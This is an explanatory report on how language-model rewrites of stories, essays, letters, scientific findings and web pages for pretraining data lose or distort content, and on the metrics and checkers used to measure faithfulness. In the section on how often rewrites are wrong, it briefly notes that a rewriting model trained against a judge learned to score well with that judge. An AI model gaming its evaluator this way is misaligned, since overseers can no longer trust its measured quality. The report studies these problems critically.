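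Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length, commas and contractions, and found that all three models shifted each one in the same direction. When told to preserve meaning, the models cut contractions by 31%, used 67% more commas, and raised the share of stories with at least one dash from 26% to 72%. They also cut first-person pronouns by 8.6%. A plain request for a rewrite had nearly the same effect.

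The study expresses these changes as effect sizes, using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average after rewriting − average before) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a feature varies. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average effect across the 13 features, ignoring sign, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

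A small change in the text can produce a large effect size. Words became 8.5% longer on average and first-person pronouns fell by almost the same percentage, but the effect sizes were 1.50 and −0.57. Average word length differs little between stories, so even a small rise gives a large effect size. The average effect sizes also mix two scales, because van Nuenen divided the change in pronouns, contractions and emotional words by how much that change varied from story to story. The study had no human editors for comparison and did not test whether readers notice the changes.

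#### Where the narrator stands

Five further measures track *narrative stance*, or how narrators position themselves towards the events they describe. The table gives average effect sizes for two of the prompts.

| Feature | Example | Preserve meaning | Preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with action or perception verbs | "walked", "heard" | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" or "we" followed by an action verb | "I saw" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
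| Causal words | "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Hindsight phrases | "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Abstract nouns | "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

In the rewritten versions, narrators act and notice less, and reflect more. They also explain less, much as the news stories in Park, Yang and Vaniushkina's experiment used fewer causal words than the matching summaries. But the originals here were already stories, so models can drop causal words even when the genre stays the same.

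Counting such words can miss changes in what a text explains. One narrator wrote that a relationship had ended on good terms "as we broke up mutually". GPT-5.4 put the good terms and the mutual decision in separate sentences, then added a "because" to explain why the couple had decided to part. The rewrite has no fewer reasons than the original, but it no longer gives the mutual decision as the reason for the good terms.

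Asking the models to preserve the author's voice cut the average effect on the 13 style features by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. Contractions returned almost to their original level, but the effect on first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what models add than over what they remove, but the table only partly supports this. Action and perception verbs, which the models had removed, came back almost completely, while most of the added hindsight stayed.

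The voice prompt could even encourage invention. One narrator was scrolling through an online server, noticed that a stranger had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and became worried. Claude added "one evening" and "Something inside me shifted", neither of which is in the source. Readers of a first-person account will take both as the narrator's report.

Van Nuenen argues that the rewrites mainly changed form, because automatic scores for similarity of meaning averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Style-transfer researchers often use such scores, but a rewrite can stay on topic and still change a claim. One narrator, an actuary, said the job involved making projections of healthcare costs. Gemini wrote that it requires "accurately forecasting" them. It also changed "what we primarily do here", which described the company, to "my primary focus".

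### Essays that change their argument

In the first of two essay experiments in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those let it write a large part of the essay. Neutral answers were 68.9% more common among these heavy users than among the 45 people without access. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them.

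The researchers attribute the neutral answers to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so random assignment doesn't rule out existing differences between the people being compared. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The questionnaire before the task had no question about participants' views on money and happiness, so nobody can tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author.

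The second experiment is better evidence about faithfulness because each revision can be compared with an original draft. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%.

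Some revisions changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In a revision for grammar, Claude reversed the first claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the reversed claim does not support.

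Another student supported self-driving cars after listing four objections to them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, reduced the objections to a concession that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. It also changed the death of a woman "at the hands of" a self-driving Uber into a "fatal Arizona collision involving" one. This wording obscures responsibility the way many of the news stories did. The researchers found that edits to these essays tended to favor self-driving cars, so the models do not push every text towards neutrality.

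#### How minimal was a minimal edit?

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models make large changes even when asked for minimal edits, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56%. However, their appendix shows that the "minimal" prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which allows it to replace every sentence.

The request to revise for grammar was closer to a minimal edit and had a much smaller effect. On one automatic measure, without the expert's comments, it changed an essay's meaning about a fifth as much as the "minimal" prompt did for GPT-5 mini, and about a ninth as much for Gemini. On another measure, adding the comments roughly tripled the effect of the grammar request. The comments could concern claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model told to fix the grammar was also given grounds for changing the content.

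The comments don't justify reversing a comparison of perks and cons, and the students changed much less after reading the same comments. But the evidence is much stronger against full rewrites than against proofreading. The researchers also say that conclusions often changed, but they don't count how many did.

### Business letters and professional editors

*Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (Janssen, Raven and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's revisions of four Dutch business letters with those of three professional editors, each with more than 20 years of experience. In late 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT revised each letter with three prompts: make it reader-friendly, rewrite it at B1 level (a European standard for intermediate language learners), or follow eight steps based on how the editors worked.

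One letter explained to an employer how to apply for benefits for a pregnant employee. Asked only to make it reader-friendly, ChatGPT congratulated the employer on the "upcoming expansion of your team", although the employee was about to go on leave. The original also said that certain sick days before the birth are deducted from the employee's maternity leave. ChatGPT's version said that illness in that period "may affect" the length of the leave, without saying how.

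ChatGPT made another error that the researchers don't mention. In the original, employers can apply no earlier than four weeks and no later than two weeks before the leave starts. ChatGPT told them to apply at least four weeks before, and in the same sentence gave two weeks as the deadline.

Janssen and colleagues judged only the editors' letters and the B1 versions to be free of errors. They suggest that B1 worked well because it gave ChatGPT the specific goal of simplifying the language while keeping the meaning. However, they seem to have judged the editors generously. In the maternity letter, one editor left out the advice to agree on a return date and working hours, which ChatGPT had kept. Where the original said "it will be determined" which benefit the employee receives, the same editor wrote "we determine" it, which makes the sender responsible for a decision that presumably belongs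 to the benefits agency.

The editors and the B1 prompt produced letters with significantly more personal pronouns than the reader-friendly prompt did. ChatGPT can therefore write more personally with the right instruction, though the test was small, with four letters and one attempt per prompt.

### Findings that become more certain

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, come closer to the comparison needed to measure the effect of genre. Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings and also rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified the same sentences for patients. A model judge compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and decided which sounded more certain. The table gives the percentage of rewrites judged more or less certain than the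 original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Rewriting as news increased the rate of changes for every model, by 5 to 27 percentage points. Claude and Gemini often wrote like science journalists, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", and dropped hedges. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find", which a newspaper would not use about someone else's study. Its increase may be small partly because it hardly changed the genre.

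For reasons that are unclear, simplifying sentences for patients reduced the changes for four of the five models. Writing for a new audience therefore doesn't always lower faithfulness more than paraphrasing does.

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, and Qwen's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse. Claude had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

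These percentages include changes that many readers would not notice. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25), although the judge matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. Belem and colleagues also found that setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the same setting reduced overgeneralization in summaries, so it is not a reliable way to keep rewrites faithful.

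### What "I saw" tells a reader

Style transfer works only if style can be separated from content. Changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" makes the writer sound more composed but reports the same thing. Other edits look just as small but change the content. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, that edit makes a true claim false.

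Removing the writer from a sentence can also change its content. Consider this invented line from a witness statement:

> I saw the van go through the red light.

A model asked for a more formal style might write:

> The van was seen going through the red light.

Both versions put the van at the light, but the court also learns from the first that the witness was there and had a view of the van. The other side's lawyer can then ask where the witness was standing and whether anything blocked the view. The second version would be just as true if the witness had only heard about the van from a neighbour who saw it, so an eyewitness account and hearsay could end up with identical wording.

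Checking whether the source entails the rewrite would not catch this loss. If the witness saw the van go through the light, then somebody saw it, so the rewrite passes. Only the reverse check would catch it, because the rewrite doesn't entail that this witness saw anything. A shorter version, "The van went through the red light", removes the observer and presents one person's observation as an established fact.

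The fall in first-person pronouns doesn't measure how often models lose this kind of information. In the story about the stranger's name, Claude changed "While I was scrolling" to "While scrolling", but the next clause still makes clear who was scrolling.

Courts have started to treat a witness's wording as part of the evidence. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NSW Government Gazette, 2025), a practice note for courts in the Australian state of New South Wales, forbids using generative AI to strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's written evidence. *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* (Legal Futures) reports that the Civil Justice Council in England and Wales has suggested a declaration that AI has not been used in this way on trial witness statements. It also reports that an association of injury lawyers told the council AI should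 do only basic tasks such as correcting grammar and spelling.

A rewrite may also affect what the witness later remembers. The law firm Dechert, commenting on a case where a witness practised answers with a chatbot, warns that honest witnesses may unconsciously adjust their accounts to match a "stronger" version. The original statement would then be a reliable record only if the witness had written it before using the chatbot.

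### Did the user ask for the changes?

Many of these changes are what the user wanted. Someone who asks a model to improve a story probably expects it to correct the spelling, add commas and remove "gonna". A study that counts such changes as effects is partly measuring how well the model followed the request. Writers may also prefer to sound less personal, and the heavy users in the essay experiment were satisfied with the result.

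This defence works well for changes to commas and contractions, but less well for changes in meaning. In some prompts, Van Nuenen explicitly asked the models to preserve meaning or voice, and they still changed claims and added feelings. A student who asks for better grammar also doesn't want the essay's premise reversed.

Users who edit the text afterwards restore only part of their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited model-written drafts brought them closer to their own writing, but the edited drafts were still more similar to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided work.

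A writer can approve a rewrite that misleads readers. Suppose a resident writes to the council, "I waited forty minutes for the number 7", and a model changes this to "Passengers have experienced long waits." The resident may like the new sentence because it sounds more official, but a councillor will think that several passengers had long waits, when the resident reported only one wait.

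## Web pages rewritten into many genres as training data

AI developers use language models to rewrite web pages as tutorials, stories, dialogues and question sets, then train new models on the results. They usually report the new models' test scores, but rarely how often the rewrites depart from the original pages. In the most direct measurement so far, 34.8% of a small model's question-and-answer rewrites were faithful before it was trained for the task, and 96.1% were faithful afterwards. None of these studies scored summaries of the same pages for faithfulness, so they can't show whether rewriting into other genres loses more faithfulness than summarizing does.

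### Why developers rewrite pages

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Maini, Seto and colleagues point out in *Rephrasing the Web* that much web text is noisy and poorly phrased, and that good text is becoming scarce. Developers can train on the same pages repeatedly, but the gains usually shrink after about four passes (Yu and Xiong, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026). A rewrite presents the same facts in new words, so the model is less likely to memorize one wording. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) suggests that question-and-answer versions may also prepare a model for conversation.

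Hardly anyone reads this text, so the idea of a licensed departure barely applies. A person knows that a story's hero is made up, but training rewards a model for predicting both invented and real details. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that asserted false facts, which changed what the models treated as true. Opening every document with a warning that it was false helped with egregious falsehoods but had no effect on plausible ones.

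Those documents all supported the same false fact, so a model is less likely to learn a false detail that appears in only one rewrite. Errors that the rewriting model makes repeatedly are a bigger risk. *It's All Training* (2026) argues that unchecked rewriting passes such errors on to the model trained on the rewrites.

### Five genres for every page

Hao, Shen and Li (2025), in *MAGA*, since retitled *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation*, turned 195 billion tokens of educational web pages into 770 billion. A small model from ByteDance, the researchers' employer, did the work in two stages:

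1. It read a page and proposed five pairs of a genre and an audience. The prompt asked for two or three sentences on each genre, covering things like form, tone and pace, and two on each audience, such as their age, job, education and goals. Some audiences had to be uninterested in the content or dislike it.
2. It rewrote the page once for each pair.

One page was about timing the switch between activity and quiet thought in chemistry lessons. The model's proposed rewrites included an academic paper for chemistry teachers, a popular science story for pupils who find chemistry difficult, and a guide for parents. The story is about Xiao Ming, an invented boy with poor grades who watches a teacher pour a magical powder into a bottle.

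A larger model scored samples of the rewrites from 1 to 5 for what the researchers call *limited consistency*, a very loose standard. A rewrite loses no points for omitting information or for adding it, even if the addition "significantly deviates from the core information" of the page. It loses points only if it has nothing in common with the page or differs so much that nobody could tell where it came from. A story in which free fares filled Tarnley's evening buses could score 5, because the judge's instructions don't mention contradictions.

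About 92% of the small model's rewrites scored 3 or more, which means they recognizably came from their source pages, but not necessarily that they were faithful to them. A final cleaning step removed rewrites that shared very few keywords with the original, which wouldn't catch a false claim that used the original's keywords.

The evidence for the method comes from benchmarks. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Adding the rewrites raised the average score from 41.2 to 43.4, and accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA rose from 5.0% to 20.4%. These scores don't measure whether the facts on any given page survived rewriting. Since the method allows additions, some of the trivia may have come from the rewriting model instead of the pages.

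### A stricter and a looser prompt

Hao and colleagues also trained two variants of the rewriting model, one with a strict prompt and one with a relaxed prompt. The strict prompt called for polishing the text for its genre and audience without changing it too heavily. The relaxed prompt called for extracting a few themes and building an entirely new text from them. The table gives the judge's scores for 15,355 rewrites by each variant.

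| Version | Scored 5 | Scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 44.4% | 93.9% |
| Standard | 24.7% | 92.1% |
| Relaxed | 2.7% | 39.0% |

The researchers then trained new models on mixtures of real pages and each kind of rewrite, and compared them with a model trained on the real pages repeated ten times. The standard and strict rewrites both improved benchmark results, while the relaxed ones made them much worse. When the relaxed rewrites were used without the original pages, scores on knowledge tests collapsed, though reasoning and mathematics still improved modestly. The relaxed set was half as large (40 billion tokens against 80 billion), so some of the damage could come from repeating it more often.

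Hao and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt gives the best balance. Their case against the strict prompt is weaker than their case against the relaxed one. It rests partly on *validation loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training. Late in training, the trend in this loss was worse with the strict rewrites than with the standard ones, much as it is when a model sees the same pages too often. But elsewhere the researchers argue that validation loss is a poor guide, because their own method also raises it while improving benchmark scores. Their finding that the strict rewrites were less varied supports their conclusion better.

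The experiment doesn't test factual strictness, however. The strict prompt limits how much the model edits, but none of its four rules requires the model to preserve facts or forbids it to add new ones. In the strict version of the chemistry story, a pupil still recalls a particular experiment in class. The researchers didn't try a prompt that demanded a complete change of form and no new facts, which would have been a better test.

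### Kimi K2's rephrased encyclopedia

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese lab Moonshot used rewritten text to train a large commercial model. Moonshot prompted a model to rewrite factual texts faithfully in various styles and from different perspectives. Because models tend to shorten long documents, the system split each one into pieces, rewrote them in order with the surrounding context, and joined the results. It rewrote mathematical documents as study notes.

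A *fidelity check* then compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. The report calls this an "initial quality control step" and gives no pass rate, threshold or count of errors. Such a comparison can miss a changed claim, as van Nuenen's rewritten personal stories showed.

Moonshot compared three ways of training an early version of K2 on the same encyclopedia text, and tested each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

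| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

Moonshot presents this as evidence that rephrasing text works better than repeating it. But about 70% of the gain came from the first rephrasing, which the model was also trained on ten times, so less repetition can't explain that part. Perhaps the rewrites were easier to learn from, or the rewriting model added useful facts. Using ten versions added only another 1.55 points, and Moonshot rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice.

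SimpleQA tests facts, so the result suggests that many facts survived rewriting. It doesn't show how many false claims the rewritten pages also contain. The report lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems of using such data more widely.

### What a benchmark can miss

The largest comparison of formats also relies on benchmarks. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had one small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrite the same collection of high-quality web pages with twelve prompts. They trained a new model on each set of rewrites, mixed half and half with original pages, and averaged its results on twelve tests. The table shows nine of the prompts and two baselines without rewriting.

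| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| *Best ordinary web collection, not rewritten* | 13.77 |
| Continuations | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
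| *The source pages, not rewritten* | 11.82 |

This study has much of the design needed to measure the effect of genre, including summaries as a control. But Niklaus and colleagues didn't check individual facts, and their test scores don't measure faithfulness. Continuing a page requires adding text that it doesn't contain, yet the continuations scored higher than the summaries. The highest-scoring format turns any page into a word problem, which requires inventing numbers if the page has none. Formats also score higher if they resemble the tests, as the researchers acknowledge, and one of the twelve tests consists of mathematical word problems.

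Following the requested format more closely didn't always produce better training data either. Among rewriting models of about the same size, Qwen 3 followed the word-problem format in all of 1,000 sampled outputs, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet across the four new formats (word problems, tables, question lists and tutorials), models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored 16.55 on average, and those trained on Qwen's scored 14.49. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in SmolLM2's outputs. In that sample, 115 of Qwen's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Across many configurations, though, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29).

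### How often the rewrites are wrong

Yu and Xiong did measure faithfulness. They used a model with about a billion parameters to turn 1,000 web pages into forms such as questions with answers, and a model judge checked whether each question was on topic and its answer correct according to the page. Without further training, 34.8% of the rewriting model's outputs passed, and 57.0% had a wrong or unsupported answer. Reinforcement learning without a reward for faithfulness raised the pass rate to 55.0%, and adding that reward raised it to 96.1%.

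The last figure is probably too high, because the model was trained with rewards from the same judge and so learned to score well with it. As an independent check, the researchers compared the names in each rewrite with those on the page. The improvement was much smaller on this measure, with 76% of rewrites scoring above 80% after the full training, compared with 62% for the untrained model.

They also had the model rephrase the same pages without changing their form, which could have served as a control for genre. However, they scored those rephrasings by similarity of meaning, so we can't compare the two error rates.

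Faithful rewrites produced better models. In a test with small models, removing the faithfulness reward lowered the average benchmark score from 50.3% to 48.5%, while repeating the original pages gave 46.8%. Without the reward, scores rose slightly on two of the three science tests and fell most on a test of common sense. A developer who checked only those two science tests would not have noticed that the rewrites had become far less faithful.

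Rephrased medical notes can both lose facts and gain unsupported ones. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) broke rephrased hospital notes into single facts. With a Llama model, the originals supported 90% of the facts in the rewrites, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the facts in the originals. A Mistral model did better, with 97% and 81%. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the share of original facts kept fell as low as 30%. Rewriting long notes in pieces preserved more facts but also added more unsupported ones. Kimi K2's system also rewrites documents in pieces, so it may face the same trade-off, though passing context between pieces could reduce it.

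An audit of 501 rewritten medical web pages in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) found that the model could invent a fluent clinical story when a page had little usable content. The model also turned hedged statements into confident ones and in one case reversed a prescribing guideline.

For training, though, factual accuracy matters more than faithfulness, because a faithful rewrite of a false page still teaches the error, while a true addition may do no harm. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a model judge to estimate the accuracy of samples of 10,000 synthetic documents. It found factual errors in 15.1% of documents from a smaller run and 8.7% from a larger one. About a third of each sample made no claims that could be judged true or false. These were new documents on related subjects, not conversions of a source, so the rates don't apply to rewritten pages.

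### How much variation to allow

Rewrites need to vary somewhat from their sources, because the most faithful rewrite is a copy, and training on copies brings back the repetition that rewriting is supposed to avoid. *RePro* (2025) describes a rephrasing model trained for both faithfulness and quality. It left out a version trained for faithfulness alone because that version would learn to copy.

Omissions also matter less in training data than in a patient's letter. If one rewrite drops a fact, another may include it, and developers can keep the original page alongside the rewrites. Both Hao's and Niklaus's teams got better average results when they included originals.

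Inventions are harder to make up for. An invented pupil like Xiao Ming is probably harmless, since other stories will have other pupils. But errors from lost hedges tend to go in the same direction. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Over millions of pages, such changes would add up, and the original pages would only partly offset them.

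Variety and fidelity also conflict less than they appear to in Hao's two prompts. Yu and Xiong's system used several formats, and it performed better with a reward for faithfulness than without one. Their largest model had only 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for commercial models. Still, it supports letting the genre vary widely while checking the facts more strictly than limited consistency does. Such a check could allow Xiao Ming in the story but reject a false claim about how the experiment works.

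## Measuring whether the content survived

Researchers need several measures to tell whether content survived a change of genre. A story can get a low similarity score even when it keeps every fact in its source. Checking each claim against the source is the most useful measure, but a memo can pass that check and still mislead its readers. The best automatic checkers scored about 86 out of 100 across 12 tests in late 2025, though none of those tests used stories, podcasts or letters written from a source document.

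### Style, content and fluency

Style-transfer researchers usually judge a rewrite on three criteria. *Style strength* is how fully the text takes on the requested style, *content preservation* is how much of the original's meaning, apart from its style, it keeps, and *fluency* is how natural and grammatical it is. For example, a polite version of a rude email should sound polite, make the same request and read well.

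*A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) reports that most researchers measure content preservation with similarity scores borrowed from other tasks. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore, which is also part of StoryScore, matches words by their meaning in context. Cosine similarity compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole sentence.

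None of these scores accounts for the requested style, so any change of wording can lower them. For example, a polite rewrite of "Send me the file today" might be "Would you be so kind as to let me have the document today?" Another rewrite, "Please send me the file on Friday," has the wrong day but gets a higher BLEU score because it shares more words with the source. An exact copy would score highest, without changing the style.

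Similarity scores had done well in earlier tests. On five existing collections of model rewrites, BERTScore's average correlation with human ratings of content preservation was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3 70B prompted as a judge. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the successful rewrites in those collections happened to stay close to their sources.

To test this, they built a set of 500 rewritten sentences covering six tasks, such as making a headline catchier or an email more polite. Each source sentence had two rewrites. One changed the style a lot and kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped name or an invented fact. GPT-4o mini generated 400 of the rewrites, and the researchers wrote the other 100. Three people rated each rewrite. The table compares correlations with human ratings on the older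 collections and the new set.

| Measure | Older collections | New set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (compares answers to questions about both texts) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity model) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| The researchers' own measure | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The design made the similarity scores almost certain to fail, because the rewrites with errors also had fewer changes. These scores can therefore fail badly, but the result doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary rewrites. Still, genre conversion resembles the new set more than the old ones, since turning a report into a story requires changing most of its wording.

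The researchers' own measure uses a small Llama model to estimate how probable each word of the rewrite is after three different instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. It keeps the highest of the three probabilities and averages their logarithms over the *n* words:

content score = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*(style), *p*(paraphrase), *p*(repeat))

A word that is improbable after all three instructions is probably new content. This test works for a polite email, but the instruction "rewrite this as a story" makes many kinds of details probable. In the Tarnley story, the measure might be no more likely to flag Maureen's idle car than the rain.

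#### What counts as the same content

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found a reliable metric for style but not for content in English, Hindi and Bengali rewrites that reversed a sentence's sentiment or removed toxic language. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.92 for style, but only 0.39 to 0.51 for content. For content in the English sentiment task, plain cosine similarity did better than GPT-4 (0.54 against 0.42), although GPT-4 was ahead when the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. No single metric exceeded 0.62 for content in any language or task. Combining several raised the best figure to 0.68, but the researchers had tuned the combination on the human ratings used to test it.

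Human ratings of content may also measure something other than faithfulness. Style-transfer researchers treat sentiment as a style, so a model can turn a negative review into a positive one and still get the top rating for content. In Pauli's set, one manually written rewrite changes a headline about the Chinese and Brazilian presidents having lunch to say that they "strengthen important ties over lunch". The researchers meant it to show preserved content, but a reader could take the stronger ties as a reported result of the meeting.

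Changes in the strength of a claim can disappear from the ratings in the same way. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) told annotators in its guidelines that "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" have the same factual meaning. A scientist who had written "consistently" would probably disagree, because "arguably" weakens the claim.

A stricter test requires entailment in both directions. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a system that rewrites informal claims before fact-checking them. It accepts a rewrite only if two-way entailment and similarity checks suggest the meaning is unchanged, and otherwise keeps the original. These checks could catch the change from "I saw the van" to "The van was seen". But they would reject almost every summary for leaving things out and almost every story for adding them, so they suit light editing better than genre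 conversion.

### Checking claim by claim

Claim-based checking avoids comparing whole texts. It usually has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that each state one thing.
2. Find the passages in the source that are most relevant to each claim.
3. Test whether those passages entail the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts, for example by calculating the share of claims that the source supports.

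To measure coverage, researchers split the source into facts and look for each one in the output. *FactSim* (2026) does this for summaries of product reviews, and also checks the facts in each summary against the reviews.

Two studies can report different coverage for the same text if they use different models for the first step, extracting claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims from each article, while Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. Omitting one claim lowers a summary's coverage by about 4.5 percentage points with a list as long as GPT-4o's and about 7 points with one as long as Gemma's.

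For the second step, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a method designed for sources too long for most checkers. For each sentence in a summary, a program finds the most similar source sentences and adds their neighbours to make short snippets. The checker then scores the summary sentence against each snippet and keeps the best result:

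score(sentence) = max over snippets of checker(sentence, snippet)

The summary's score is the average over its sentences. Keeping only the best match for each sentence can hide a qualification elsewhere in the source. Suppose a story includes the sentence "The trial showed what free fares can do." The report's passage about the 12% rise gives it some support, and a mention elsewhere in the report that the trial had no comparison town can't lower the score.

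The third step requires deciding how much inference to allow. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) explicitly instructs its judge of novel summaries to accept reasonable conclusions and clearly implied information. Allowing such inferences is sensible for fiction, but it can also let through a diagnosis that no doctor made, as the looser definition for SOAP notes showed.

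Averaging in the last step lets many harmless sentences outweigh one dangerous error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) instead counts every claim the source does not entail as a violation, and attaches the relevant source sentences so a person can check the verdict. Maureen's purse would also count as a violation under this rule.

### Which checkers are most accurate

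Early tools such as QuestEval used small models. SummaC, from 2022, tested entailment between pairs of sentences. AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from several tasks. MiniCheck, from 2024, was trained on about 35,000 examples written by larger models and came close to GPT-4o's accuracy at the time.

Si and colleagues compared newer checkers on 12 sets of claims paired with documents. Each checker's score is the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, on a scale from 0 to 100.

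| Checker | Average score |
|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |

FaithLens is the researchers' own model, and its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter. Its advantage is price, since checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The comparison predates the models released in 2026, so the ranking has probably changed. The researchers used a cleaned version of the data because about 9% of the original examples were ambiguous and another 7% had the wrong label. Stories probably contain more borderline claims than the cleaned data.

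Splitting the claims further barely changed these scores. FaithLens rose by 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 fell by 0.2. A good checker can therefore judge a whole sentence, but researchers still need a consistent way to count claims.

Some newer checkers also explain what is wrong. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to point to the relevant source text and sort errors into six types, including exaggerated numbers and *scope inflation*, which is close to the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. The model was much less accurate than simpler checkers, scoring 69.0 on a test where MiniCheck scored 81.2 and ClearCheck about 84. Training a larger version further on its weak points raised its scores on one benchmark by up to 15 points but lowered them on another by 10 to 14. A developer who tunes a checker for podcasts should therefore retest it on the other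 genres it will be used for.

A checker's accuracy can also depend on the language. In Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, MiniCheck's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful answers, was 79.1% in English, 71.5% in German and 66.1% in French. The answers differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap, but English results are not a reliable guide to how well a checker will work on German patient letters.

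#### Why checker errors matter for comparing genres

Even an accurate checker can greatly misestimate a low error rate. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from summaries. The best model judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

Suppose the source fails to support 5% of a summary's sentences, and a judge misclassifies 10% of the supported sentences and 10% of the unsupported ones. It will correctly flag 4.5% of all the sentences and wrongly flag another 9.5%. The reported error rate is then 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

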